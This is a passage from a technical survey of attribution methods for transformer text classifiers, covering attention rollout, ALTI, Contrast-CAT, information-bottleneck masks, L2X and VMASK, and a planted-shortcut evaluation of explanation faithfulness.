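Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats each attention weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes the maximum flow from each input token to the output. A path's strength is its smallest weight. Computation time grows with the fourth power of the text's length, compared with the square for rollout, so *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left flow out of its experiments.

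They tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". They compared the scores with a form of leave-one-out that replaces each word in turn with an unknown-word token. In the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. In the third layer, the correlation for raw attention was −0.11.

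The improvement almost disappeared on sentiment classification. For DistilBERT on 100 SST sentences, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Rollout accounts for where information came from, but its scores are still shares of a total, so they don't show whether a word counts for or against a particular label. It also gives the residual connection half the weight in every layer, whatever the layer does.

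### Weighting by the values

Even within one layer, a large weight can have little effect if the vector it multiplies is short. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) calculates that a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes a vector of length 2, twice as long as the contribution of a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measure the length of the weighted vector,

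$$\|\alpha_t f(x_t)\|$$

where $f(x_t)$ is the value of token t after the head's output matrix, and not the class score. This value-weighted attention resolved a puzzle about BERT. Earlier work had found that BERT gives remarkably large attention weights to the separator token, which marks the boundary between passages, although changing those weights hardly affects its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's vectors are short where its weights are large, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and length. The two factors largely cancel.

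Common words show a similar effect. Rarer words tended to have longer transformed vectors (rank correlation 0.75), while attention weights had almost no relation to word frequency. BERT reduces the contribution of words like "the" by shortening their vectors, so a heat-map of attention weights does not show the reduction.

Length ignores direction, though, and two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, address this with a method called ALTI. It writes the attention block's output at position i as a sum of one vector per token, $T_i(x_j)$, plus constants. The sum includes the actual residual connection, so ALTI does not assume that it counts for half. A token's contribution depends on how close its vector lies to the block's output $y_i$:

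$$c_{i,j} \propto \max\big(0,\; \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_i(x_j)\|_1\big)$$

A vector that points away from the output gets a contribution of zero. ALTI then rescales the contributions at each position to sum to 1 and multiplies the layers' contribution matrices together, as rollout does with attention matrices.

Ferrando and colleagues measured comprehensiveness for BERT on SST and found 0.074 for rollout, 0.174 for a method that combines rollout with vector lengths, and 0.317 for ALTI. The best version of integrated gradients scored 0.223, but it reduced each token's vector with an L2 norm, which discards the sign. ALTI's scores are also unsigned, and the method stops before the final classification layer. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore cannot explain why the model chose one label rather than another.

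Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey lists two standard attribution methods for transformers, rollout and layer-wise relevance propagation (the family that includes AttnLRP). *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* combines relevance propagation with gradients to produce scores for a particular label. *Learning to Explain* (2026) uses supervised learning to obtain token scores from attention patterns.

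### Contrast-CAT

A further group of methods starts from the vectors inside the network, called activations, and uses attention only as one factor. Contrast-CAT, the method that Han and colleagues proposed in 2025, is one of them. Its score for token i and label c is

$$I_i = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \bar\alpha_i^{\ell}\;\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A_i^{\ell}} \cdot \big(A_i^{\ell} - R_i^{\ell}\big)$$

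where $A_i^\ell$ is the token's vector after layer ℓ and $\bar\alpha_i^\ell$ is its average attention weight there. $R_i^\ell$ is the vector at the same position when the classifier reads a reference text to which it gives label c a probability below 0.001. Each term is gradient times input with a real text as the baseline, calculated at every layer. The gradient supplies the sign and the label that attention lacks.

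Han and colleagues calculate this score with 30 reference texts. They run a deletion test on each resulting list, keep only the lists whose average drop exceeds the mean by at least one standard deviation, and average those.

The Contrast-CAT paper evaluated explanations of BERT's predictions on four datasets by removing 10% to 90% of the tokens and calculating the area under the AOPC curve (higher is better). On SST, Contrast-CAT scored 0.654, compared with 0.463 for the best earlier method, 0.386 for raw attention and 0.329 for rollout. The comparison favours Contrast-CAT, because its filter selects lists of token scores with a deletion test on the same text, and the evaluation is another deletion test. The contrast between labels matters, since choosing references with the same label as the text reduced Contrast-CAT's score to 0.089.

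Multiplying each attention weight by the gradient with respect to that weight was one of the weakest methods in the comparison, with an area of only 0.109 on SST. But when Han and colleagues removed the lowest-scored tokens first, the area was 0.681. Reversing the method's ranking would therefore have put it ahead of Contrast-CAT on SST and on Amazon reviews (0.707 against 0.703), though Contrast-CAT would have stayed ahead on the other two datasets. Such a consistently reversed ranking suggests that the scores are informative but have a problem with their sign. In the single-head formula, weight times gradient is $\alpha_t u_t$, each token's actual contribution to the class score.

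Contrast-CAT still depends on gradients computed at the full text. It would score both words zero with any reference if applied directly to the inputs of the "either suffices" rule, because both gradients are zero there.

### What the weights leave out

Lopardo and colleagues derive the gradient and LIME scores for their single-layer classifier, so that all three kinds of explanation can be compared in the same symbols. Their Theorem 4.1 gives the gradient with respect to the embedding of token t, averaged over K heads:

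$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \frac1K \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left[ \alpha_t^{(i)} \big(W_v^{(i)}\big)^{\!\top} \big(W_\ell^{(i)}\big)^{\!\top} + \frac{\alpha_t^{(i)}}{\sqrt d}\, W_\ell^{(i)} \Big( v_t^{(i)} - \sum_s \alpha_s^{(i)} v_s^{(i)} \Big) \big(W_k^{(i)}\big)^{\!\top} q^{(i)} \right]$$

The two terms correspond to the two ways in which a token affects the output. Changing its embedding changes the value it contributes, which is the first term. It also changes the token's key, and therefore how the weight is divided between this token and the others, which is the second term. For a single head, taking the dot product with the embedding simplifies the formula to

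$$e_t \cdot \nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t \big[\, u_t + r_t\,(u_t - f) \,\big]$$

This is gradient times input. The attention weight is only the factor in front. It leaves out $u_t$, which determines whether the token's value raises or lowers the class score, and the difference $u_t - f$, which determines whether giving the token more weight would raise or lower the average.

The common factor $\alpha_t$ explains why attention and gradients correlate at all. It also explains the high correlations that Jain and Wallace found for networks that process words separately. They held the attention weights fixed when they calculated gradients, which removes the second term, and they took absolute values, so their gradient score for such a network is close to $\alpha_t |u_t|$.

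Theorem 5.1 gives the corresponding formula for LIME, which in this version replaces deleted words with an unknown-word token h. For a word j that occurs once, at position t, the coefficient is approximately

$$\beta_j \approx \frac{3}{2K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} W_\ell^{(i)} \Big( \alpha_t^{(i)} v_t^{(i)} - \alpha_{h,t}^{(i)} v_{h,t}^{(i)} \Big)$$

where $\alpha_{h,t}$ and $v_{h,t}$ are the weight and the value at that position when unknown-word tokens replace the whole text. With a single head, this is 3/2 times $\alpha_t u_t - \alpha_{h,t} u_{h,t}$, the word's contribution minus the replacement's contribution. LIME thus takes account of the final layer, as the gradient does. If $u_t$ is zero, the word's attention weight has no effect on its score, however large it is. The replacement matters too, because a word that contributes as much as the unknown-word token gets a score near zero.

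The theorem assumes a large bandwidth, distinct words and a long text in a much longer window, with padding in the remaining positions. (The printed error term has a positive exponent, but the proof gives negative powers, so the error shrinks as the window grows.) Under these conditions, replacing a few words barely changes the softmax's denominator, so the classifier is close to a sum of separate word effects. The theorem therefore covers a case in which words hardly interact.

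The factor 3/2 appears to be a slip. The proof assumes that word j is still present but treats every number of deleted words as equally likely, although a word is more likely to remain when LIME deletes few words. Correcting this gives a factor of 1, which matches Mardaoui and Garreau's coefficient for a one-word rule, and does not change the ranking of the words. The formula also ignores the small shifts in all the other weights when a word is deleted. The gradient formula includes these shifts through $u_t - f$, and they can add up in a long window.

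Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradient and perturbation methods capture more useful information than attention weights do. Their proofs cover one layer without residual connections or further nonlinear steps, so they do not show how large the differences are in a model such as BERT.

### Why an average cannot negate

The weighted average also limits which of the four two-word rules a single attention head can compute. Suppose each word's value is fixed, meaning that it does not depend on the other word. Under the negation rule, "not" alone has a class score of 0 and "good" alone has a score of 2. For "not good", the head outputs

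$$\alpha \cdot 0 + (1-\alpha) \cdot 2$$

which lies between 0 and 2 for every possible weight. With 0.9 of the weight on "not", the score is 0.2. The head can weaken "good" but cannot reach −2.

"Must see" fails for the same reason, since an average of 0 and 0 is 0. A head can represent the "either suffices" rule easily, because "superb" and "brilliant" each have a score of 2, and so does any average of them. The weights could be (0.5, 0.5) or (0.99, 0.01) without changing the output, as in Jain and Wallace's shuffling experiment. A head can also approximate the sum rule if a third position with a value of 0 has most of the weight. For example, if each compliment has a value of 101 and receives a hundredth of that position's weight, one compliment gives a score of 1 and two give 1.98.

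A second head makes negation possible even with fixed values. Suppose the first head gives "good" a value of 4 and "not" a value of 0, and moves nearly all its weight to "not" whenever that word is present. The second head gives "good" a value of −2 and ignores "not". If the class score is the sum of the two heads' outputs, "good" alone scores about 4 − 2 = 2, and "not good" scores about 0 − 2 = −2.

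Attention averaged over the two heads then gives each word about half the weight. Weighting the attention by the values makes the explanation worse. The value of "not" is 0, so the word gets a score of zero, even though removing it raises the class score by 4. Its entire effect comes from drawing weight away from "good".

With a single head and a linear final layer, the flip has to happen earlier. In the two-layer example used for rollout, the first layer copies information from "not" into the position of "good". The rest of that layer, a small nonlinear network, can then turn the combination into a vector with a negative score. The last attention layer puts 0.9 of its weight on that vector. A heat-map of this layer would highlight "good" as the main reason for a negative label, although the vector at that position represents "not good".

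Rollout divides the credit more evenly, at 0.23 and 0.27, but it multiplies only attention weights and ignores the nonlinear network between them. The scores would be the same even if that network discarded the information about "not" and the classifier labelled the text positive. The first layer's weight of 0.8 between the two words does not account for that network either, so it is not a reliable measure of their interaction. Attention weights also correlate only weakly with Shapley interaction values.

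## Information bottlenecks: learning which words the decision needs

An attention weight measures how much of a vector one layer takes in, but not whether the decision depends on that vector. Information-bottleneck methods test this dependence by adding noise inside the classifier. They search for the most noise that leaves the predicted label unchanged, and score each word by how much information still gets through.

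### The objective

Let X be the text, Y the label and Z a compressed version of X. Naftali Tishby and colleagues, who introduced the information bottleneck in 2000, choose Z to maximise

$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(Z;X)$$

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(A;B) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}\right]$$

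Mutual information is zero when A and B are independent. If half of all reviews are positive, a Z that determines the label has one bit of information about Y. Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

The first term of the objective rewards Z for predicting the label, and the second is a penalty of β for every bit that Z retains about the text. There is no reason to discard anything if β is zero, or to keep anything if β is 1 or more. The upper limit is 1 because Z depends only on the text, so it can't contain more information about the label than about the text.

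If a classifier always assigns the same label to the same text, the best possible Z is the label itself. It predicts the classifier's output perfectly and contains no other information, but it doesn't show which words the decision needed. Attribution methods therefore restrict Z to a version of the text, or of the classifier's internal vectors, with some parts hidden or blurred.

### Adding noise to a trained network

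Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, developed such a method for image classifiers. They leave the trained network's parameters unchanged and insert a noisy layer in the middle. If R is the vector of numbers that a chosen layer produces, the next layer receives

$$Z = \lambda R + (1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon$$

where ε is random noise and λ lies between 0 and 1, with a separate value for each number in R. At λ = 1 the original number passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise remains. The noise has the same mean and variance as that number usually has across many inputs, so the later layers receive values of a familiar size. It does not reproduce the correlations between the numbers, however, so a fully noised vector is still unlike those the network normally produces.

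The method adjusts the λ values for one input at a time to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_I$$

The first part is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the label's probability. It stands in for I(Z;Y) because the average cross-entropy cannot fall below the uncertainty about the label that remains once Z is known. The second part estimates how much information gets through. Every λ starts at 0.993, which lets almost everything pass. The method then takes ten optimisation steps, each with ten noisy copies of the input, so one heat-map takes 100 runs of the network.

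For a single number, let u be its distance from its usual mean, in standard deviations. The information that passes is then

$$\tfrac12\big[\lambda^2 u^2 + (1-\lambda)^2 - 1\big] - \ln(1-\lambda)$$

in nats. At λ = 0 this is zero. At λ = 0.5 it comes to 0.46 bits for a number at its mean and 1.18 bits for one two standard deviations away, so unusual values count for more at the same noise level. The score of an image region, or of a token, is the sum over all the numbers at its position. In one of Schulz and colleagues' heat-maps, the faces of some monkeys score up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree scores close to zero.

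These bits measure information about the internal vectors rather than the label. At λ = 0.993, a vector of 768 numbers, all at their means, would start with about 5,000 bits, while choosing between positive and negative needs at most one bit. The second part of the loss is therefore far larger than the first, and practical values of β are tiny, such as 0.00001.

### The upper bound

Computing the mutual information exactly would require p(z), the distribution of Z over all possible inputs, which nobody can calculate for a real network. Schulz and colleagues replace it with a simpler distribution q(z), which treats all the numbers in Z as independent and normally distributed. To see the effect of this, start from the definition

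$$I(R;Z) = \iint p(r,z)\,\log\frac{p(z\mid r)}{p(z)}\,dz\,dr$$

Multiplying the fraction by q(z)/q(z) and splitting the logarithm gives

$$I(R;Z) = \iint p(r,z)\,\log\frac{p(z\mid r)}{q(z)}\,dz\,dr \;-\; \int p(z)\,\log\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}\,dz$$

Both terms are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which are zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise:

$$I(R;Z) = \mathbb{E}_R\big[D_{KL}(P(Z\mid R)\,\|\,Q(Z))\big] - D_{KL}(P(Z)\,\|\,Q(Z))$$

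The first term is $\mathcal{L}_I$, which is easy to compute because it compares two normal distributions. The second term is never negative, so leaving it out can only make the estimate too high.

The overestimate equals the omitted term, which grows when the numbers in Z are correlated. If two words provide the same information, $\mathcal{L}_I$ counts it twice.

### What a score of zero guarantees

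Schulz and colleagues state that if $\mathcal{L}_I$ is zero for an area, the network does not need information from that area for its prediction, though it might still use this information when no noise is present. A zero score means the network could still predict the label after the method replaced everything at that position with noise. If "brilliant" scores zero in "superb, brilliant", then "superb" was enough, but the unmodified classifier may well have used both words.

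This guarantee is stronger than a zero score from leave-one-out because the bottleneck hides all the zero-scored positions together, whereas leave-one-out removes only one word at a time.

The guarantee holds only if the network's prediction stays the same after the noise is added. When Schulz and colleagues set β very high, the method discarded all information and the probability of the correct class fell to 0. Zero scores in such a heat-map are not evidence of what the network does or doesn't need. In practice, the scores also only come close to zero, because the formula for λ never gives exactly 0.

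A word that opposes the label can also get a low score. After optimisation, the network usually predicted the label with a probability close to 1, which Schulz and colleagues take as a sign that the noise had removed only evidence against the label. When the method explains a negative label for "handsome but unfulfilling", hiding "handsome" lowers the loss, so the word may score near zero even if it strongly affected the original class score.

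On images, the method outperformed ten baselines in five of six settings. The clearest result came from photographs in which a box marked the object. With ResNet-50, a standard image network, 62% of the highest-scored pixels lay inside the box, compared with 47% for the best alternative. The margins were much smaller in a deletion test, even though Schulz and colleagues had used that test to choose the method's settings.

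### From images to BERT

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, applied the method to BERT. For most datasets they inserted the noise after the ninth of its twelve layers. They then removed the highest-scoring 11% of tokens and measured how much the label's probability dropped in the original classifier, without noise.

| Dataset | Bottleneck | Integrated gradients | LIME | Random |
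|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.229 | 0.090 | 0.038 | 0.011 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI, familiar genres) | 0.374 | 0.226 | 0.244 | 0.106 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI, new genres) | 0.367 | 0.233 | 0.260 | 0.106 |
| Sentence pairs (RTE) | 0.059 | 0.043 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| News topics (AG News) | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.008 |

In MNLI and RTE, the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another. The bottleneck did best on both tasks, though the RTE result comes from only 277 examples. It also did best on film reviews, but it came last of the three methods on AG News. All the drops on AG News were small, probably because a news item contains many words that identify its topic.

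The competing methods also evaluated few inputs per text. LIME used 100 samples because of memory limits, while its text software uses 5,000 by default. Integrated gradients used ten points on the line, although its inventors found that 20 to 300 were usually necessary. Explaining 25,000 texts took about 10 hours with the bottleneck, 13 with LIME and 2 with integrated gradients, so integrated gradients could have used about 50 points in the time the bottleneck took. The bottleneck's large lead on IMDB may therefore be due as much to these settings as to differences between the methods.

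### The price of a bit

The user has to choose β, and the heat-map depends on it. At β = 0.0000001, Jiang and colleagues found that most information passed and most words in their example were highlighted. For values up to 0.000001, the deletion results were similar to those obtained with the layer's raw output as the scores, so the optimisation had contributed little. At very high β, Schulz and colleagues got uniform, uninformative heat-maps.

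As a rule of thumb, Jiang and colleagues set β to about ten times the ratio of the classification loss to the information loss. This makes the two parts of the objective roughly comparable in size, but it doesn't identify a correct value. As with the bandwidth in LIME, a reader of the heat-map rarely sees what β was set to.

### Positions are not words

The choice of layer matters even more, because it changes what the scores refer to. Jiang and colleagues tried all twelve layers on 1,000 film reviews. Earlier layers generally gave larger drops in the deletion test, but layers 8 and 9 gave the largest. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the vectors after layer 1 still represent individual words, while layers 8 and 9 contain most of what the classifier needs. Other research had found that stopping BERT after one of these two layers hardly affects its predictions.

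After layer 9, however, noise at the position of "good" can also destroy information from "not" that the vector there now contains. A score of zero then means that the later layers do not need the vector at that position. The word itself may still be essential, because other positions may have copied its information in earlier layers.

This is clearest at the last layer, where the label depends only on the classification token's final vector. Noise at every other position has no effect on the output, so the best bottleneck there would give every word in the review zero bits.

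De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, observed this pattern in a sentiment classifier based on BERT. The special tokens at the start and end of the text could be dropped from the input without harm, but their internal vectors were the most important. In the last layer, Schulz and colleagues' method gave the classification token the highest score in 71% of texts, while De Cao and colleagues' method, DiffMask, did so in 99%.

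Jiang and colleagues' examples suggest that positions often still correspond to words. In a positive review, "liked" and "intrigued" had the highest scores in most layers. Their deletion test removed the words themselves, so its results are also evidence that the high-scored positions matched useful words on IMDB.

Mixed vectors can even help when a word matters only in context. Fomicheva and colleagues used internal vectors to find errors in machine translations, where a word is wrong only in relation to the source sentence. But the bottleneck identified the errors less well than the alternatives, as measured by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a wrong word scores higher than a correct one. Over three language pairs, this was 0.58 to 0.65 for the bottleneck, 0.66 to 0.75 for integrated gradients and 0.65 to 0.79 for attention weights. The test compares scores with human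 corrections, so it measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

### The hindsight problem

De Cao and colleagues developed DiffMask in response to what they call hindsight bias in methods that fit a mask to one text at a time. They argue that being able to drop a word does not mean that the model ignored it when making its decision.

They demonstrate it with a network that reads a sequence of digits and decides, for example, whether it contains more 8s than 1s. The network answers almost perfectly, so it must count every 8 and every 1. But a search for the smallest input that preserves the answer keeps only one 8, because one 8 and no 1s gives the same answer. Schulz and colleagues' method also removes too much, giving low scores to some digits that the network had to count.

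DiffMask trains small networks over a whole dataset to predict which tokens can be dropped, using what the model has computed up to a given layer. It minimises the number of tokens kept while keeping the output close to the original. In the counting task, it kept every digit when it used only the embeddings, since they don't indicate which digits matter. When it also used the layer that processes the question, it kept all the 8s and 1s and dropped the rest. Its scores for the internal vectors matched the known answer with an average divergence of 0.00 nats, compared with 0.18 for Schulz and colleagues' method and 0.27 for integrated gradients.

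The counting task suits DiffMask, since one layer filters the digits and the next counts them. A real classifier rarely separates the two steps so neatly. But the criticism applies to any mask that an optimiser fits when the final output is already known. Such a mask identifies a part of the text that is enough to produce that output, which may be much smaller than the part the classifier used.

### L2X: a trained selector

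L2X comes from the 2018 paper *Learning to Explain*, which is unrelated to the 2026 work of the same name. Instead of charging for information, it fixes the number of words at k and looks for the set S that maximises

$$I(X_S;Y)$$

where $X_S$ is the text with only those k words and Y is the output of the classifier being explained. There is no need for β, because k limits the information directly.

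L2X trains two networks together. The selector takes the full text and gives every word a weight, and the predictor receives only the selected words and is trained to reproduce the classifier's output. The predictor's success provides a lower bound on the mutual information between the selected words and that output. Because choosing words is an all-or-nothing step with no useful gradient, training uses a smooth approximation in which words can be partly selected. After training, explaining a text takes a single pass through the selector.

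In the main text experiment, L2X picked ten words from each IMDB review, which averaged 231 words. Given only those ten words, the original classifier assigned 90.8% of the reviews the same label it had assigned from the full text. People who saw the ten words agreed with the classifier's label 84.4% of the time.

L2X can also find features that matter only together. In one test, the label depended on the product of two numbers, neither of which predicted the label alone. L2X tied with KernelSHAP and a gradient-based method for the best ranking of these two features among ten. The selector can find such features because its training rewards whole sets of features, although it reports one weight per feature.

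### VMASK: changing the classifier

VMASK, from Chen and Ji (2020), in *Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, uses the information bottleneck to train a classifier that relies on fewer words. It places a random on-off mask after the embeddings and learns the mask's probabilities together with the rest of the classifier. Each word in the vocabulary has one probability of staying on, which is the same in every text. If R is the list of masks for a text, training maximises

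$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y \mid R, x)\big] + \beta\, H(R \mid x)$$

where H is entropy, the uncertainty about which words stay on. This follows from the bottleneck objective if the reference distribution for each mask is a fair coin. The formula therefore doesn't push unimportant words towards 0, as one might expect. A probability of 0.5 costs nothing, while always keeping a word or always dropping it costs one bit, multiplied by β. In a classifier trained on Yelp reviews, very common words stayed near 0.5 and the top sentiment words rose above 0.8.

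Chen and Ji trained three kinds of network on seven datasets, and VMASK improved accuracy in all 21 combinations. Some gains were negligible, but BERT's accuracy on IMDB rose from 91.80% to 93.04%. LIME's explanations also scored better with VMASK in most deletion tests. For BERT on SST-2, removing LIME's top five words lowered the label's probability by 46.9 percentage points with VMASK and by 35.9 without it. LIME was the same in both cases, so the larger drop suggests that the classifier trained with VMASK depends more heavily on a few words.

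VMASK's mask probabilities describe the whole task rather than a single decision. "Good" has the same probability in "good" and in "not good", so the probabilities cannot explain why the two phrases get different labels. They also describe only the classifier they were trained with, so they cannot be used to audit an existing one.

*Learning Intrinsic Dimension via Information Bottleneck for Explainable Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) also modifies the classifier, but compresses the embeddings instead of hiding words. The task is to judge the opinion about one aspect of a restaurant or laptop, such as its food or battery. Using 100 to 300 of the 768 numbers in BERT's vectors usually gave similar results to using all of them, so the method learns a much shorter version of each embedding. It combines gradient times input for the short and full versions. On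 one restaurant dataset, a deletion score based on accuracy rose from 9.9 with the ordinary gradient to 28.4 with this method. Because the compression is part of training, this gain again reflects changes to both the classifier and its explanation.

### Can the choice of words contain the answer?

L2X is flawed because it trains the selector and the predictor together. The selector processes the whole input, so it can predict the label itself and encode it in its selection. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) gives the example of a selector that selects a full stop for every positive text and a comma for every negative one. The predictor soon learns this code and labels every text correctly, although the punctuation has nothing to do with sentiment.

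*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that this happens. L2X, trained to classify images of handwritten digits from a single selected pixel, reached 96.0% accuracy. One pixel contains almost no information about the digit, but L2X can use the pixel's location to encode which of the ten digits to predict. A separately trained predictor given the same pixels was only 11.4% accurate, about the same as guessing.

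They also proved that such a code can be the best solution, not just an accident of training. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as labels, and the objective penalizes each selected feature, then the best solution selects at most one feature per input.

A second proof concerns features that only determine which other features matter. In the paper's medical example, a blood test for heart damage indicates whether doctors should rely on heart imaging or on a chest X-ray. The selector can use the blood test to choose the appropriate scan and leave the test out of its selection. The predictor can still infer the test's result from which scan it receives. In simulated data with such a feature, L2X selected it in only 24% to 62% of cases.

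Jethani and colleagues solve this by training the predictor separately. It learns to predict the label from inputs in which each feature has a 50% chance of being hidden, much like the classifiers that Hase and colleagues retrained on masked text. Because these random masks are unrelated to the label, the predictor cannot learn a code. They then train the selector against this predictor. Their method, REAL-X, reached 93.8% accuracy on the digits and 86.7% with the independent evaluator. In the simulated data, it always selected the feature that L2X often missed.

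Training a new evaluator on the selected features would not be a fair test, because the evaluator could learn the code too. *Don't be fooled* (2023) makes this point about evaluations that retrain a model for each explanation method, and also recommends a single evaluator trained on random masks.

The objection applies less to L2X's result on film reviews, because the 90.8% agreement came from the original classifier, which had never trained with the selector and could not have learned its code. But the selector can still mislead in a subtler way. Given a mixed review, it can classify the review as positive and then select ten positive words. Those words are real evidence, so an independent evaluator would also predict "positive", but the explanation would leave out the negative words that the positive ones had to outweigh in the classifier's prediction.

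The same reasoning applies to Schulz and colleagues' method. Its network stays fixed, so no predictor can learn a code from the pattern of noise. But the optimiser uses the label and can mask any evidence against it.

### Related work on large language models

*Noiser* (2025) applies part of this approach to language models. It adds a bounded amount of noise to the input to score how much each earlier token mattered for the next one. Unlike the method of Schulz and colleagues, which also adds noise, it does not use an information bottleneck.

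The substitution score that Shilpika and colleagues use for prompt tokens is also in bits if its logarithm has base 2, but it measures information about the reply. It is negative for tokens that made the reply less likely, whereas a bottleneck's score is never negative because it measures only how much information passes.

*What do your logits know?* (2026) starts from the bottleneck idea but measures which information is still present in a model's output, whereas Schulz and colleagues measure which information isn't needed to produce it. In its experiments, a model sees an image and answers in one word whether it contains a certain object. Small classifiers then learn to recover other facts about the image, such as the colour of background objects, from the numbers that produce that word.

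### The four rules

A simplified mask makes it possible to compare the bottleneck with the earlier methods. Suppose each word is either kept or hidden, and the method minimises

$$|f(\text{full text}) - f(\text{kept words})| + \beta \times (\text{number of words kept})$$

The first part penalises changes in the class score, and the second applies a fixed penalty per word instead of per bit. This gives the following losses.

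| Rule | Keep both | Keep one | Keep neither | Best for β below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2β | 1 + β | 2 | Both |
| Both needed | 2β | 2 + β | 2 | Both |
| Either suffices | 2β | β | 2 | Either one |
| Negation | 2β | 2 + β ("not") or 4 + β ("good") | 2 | Both |

The mask keeps both words of "not good", so it avoids the Shapley value's misleading zero for "good". But it does not show that the two words have opposite effects, and it is the same under the sum, "both needed" and negation rules. When β is between 1 and 2, the mask hides every word under those three rules but still keeps one word of "superb, brilliant". With the cross-entropy that Schulz and colleagues use, the best masks match those in the table only when β is below about 0.18.

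Under "either suffices", the formula gives no reason to prefer one word to the other. Suppose the mask keeps "superb" with probability p and "brilliant" with probability q, independently. The expected loss is

$$2(1-p)(1-q) + \beta(p+q)$$

If β is 0.5, keeping exactly one word gives a loss of 0.5. If the method treats the words alike, the lowest loss it can reach is 0.875, by keeping each with probability 0.75. An optimiser that starts with both probabilities near 1 will first lower both, and then a small random difference will send one back up to 1 and the other down to 0. Schulz and colleagues warn that their method may discard some of the evidence when an image contains several objects of the same class, and that its heat-maps vary slightly from run to run.

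The starting point also matters in the "both needed" case. With β = 0.5, a mask that starts near 1 correctly keeps both words. If both probabilities start at 0.1, the optimiser hides both words, because each seems useless when the other is usually missing. Starting with almost all the information, as Schulz and colleagues do, avoids this.

These difficulties arise partly because the methods treat words as independent. Schulz and colleagues assume independence when they estimate the information, so they overestimate how much redundant evidence contributes. VMASK draws each word's mask independently. Independent masks can keep two redundant words or drop both, but they cannot represent a choice to keep exactly one of them, no matter which, because the second mask would have to depend on the first. Masks that act on groups of words relax this assumption.

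L2X differs because the user sets k, the number of words it selects, in advance. For a two-word text, it returns one word if k is 1 and both if k is 2, whatever the rule.

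## A test with planted two-word shortcuts

The words that matter are known for the four two-word rules but usually not for a trained classifier, so when a heat-map looks odd, either the classifier or the attribution method may be at fault. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, by Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues at Google Research, gives an example from a BERT classifier of film reviews. For one sentence, the L2 norm of the gradient gives the token "eastwood" the highest score, gradient times input and LIME give it the lowest, and integrated gradients places it in the middle. A developer who suspects that the classifier links certain names to certain labels could not tell from these scores whether it does.

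Sarpong and Commey recommend testing explanations with a planted shortcut, because human annotations measure plausibility, not faithfulness. If researchers put a pattern into the training data and confirm that the classifier uses it, they know which tokens should score highest.

### Planting the tokens

Classifiers also pick up such patterns without help. Earlier research found that BERT classifiers trained on IMDB largely ignore the rest of a review that contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". This shortcut needs several tokens, since "3" alone is no sign of a negative review. Bastings and colleagues therefore planted three kinds of shortcut, using invented tokens that appear nowhere in the original data:

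- Single token: the token #0 or #1 determines the label by itself.
- Token in context: #0 or #1 determines the label, but only if a special context token is also present.
- Ordered pair: the text contains both #0 and #1, and whichever comes first determines the label.

Both two-token shortcuts resemble the "both needed" rule, because deleting either token removes the evidence. The ordered-pair shortcut also depends on the order of its tokens, which a rule about presence and absence cannot express.

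To plant a shortcut, the researchers copied random texts from a dataset, inserted the shortcut's tokens at random positions and set the label to match the shortcut, regardless of the text's content. The tokens in a two-token shortcut were at most 50 tokens apart. The added texts made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, the researchers also inserted just one of the tokens into some of the original texts and left the labels unchanged, to teach the classifier that neither token alone indicates the label.

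They did this with three datasets: SST-2, whose sentences average 20 tokens; IMDB, whose reviews are about ten times longer; and Toxicity, a set of Wikipedia comments, 9% of which are toxic. For each combination of dataset and shortcut, they trained a BERT classifier and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network.

Two checks support the claim that the classifiers used the planted tokens. On new texts that all contained the shortcut, every classifier trained with it was at least 99.7% accurate. Classifiers trained on the original data had only chance accuracy (50%) on the same texts, so the other words did not help predict the label. On ordinary texts, accuracy dropped by an average of at most 0.6 percentage points.

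However, these checks don't rule out a classifier that uses #0 or #1 and ignores the context token. Such a classifier would also be 100% accurate, because all the texts in the two-token tests contain both tokens. The decoys discourage this behavior during training, but the paper reports no separate accuracy for texts with decoys. A method that finds only one of the two tokens could therefore, in principle, be right about the classifier.

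### Precision at k and mean rank

Let D be the set of test texts, $G(x)$ the k planted tokens in text x, and $T_r(x)$ the r highest-scored tokens. Precision at k is the average share of planted tokens among the top k:

$$\text{p@}k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{|T_k(x) \cap G(x)|}{k}$$

Here k is 1 for the single token and 2 for the other shortcuts. Mean rank is how far down the list one has to read, on average, to find all the planted tokens:

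$$\text{rank} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \min\{r : G(x) \subseteq T_r(x)\}$$

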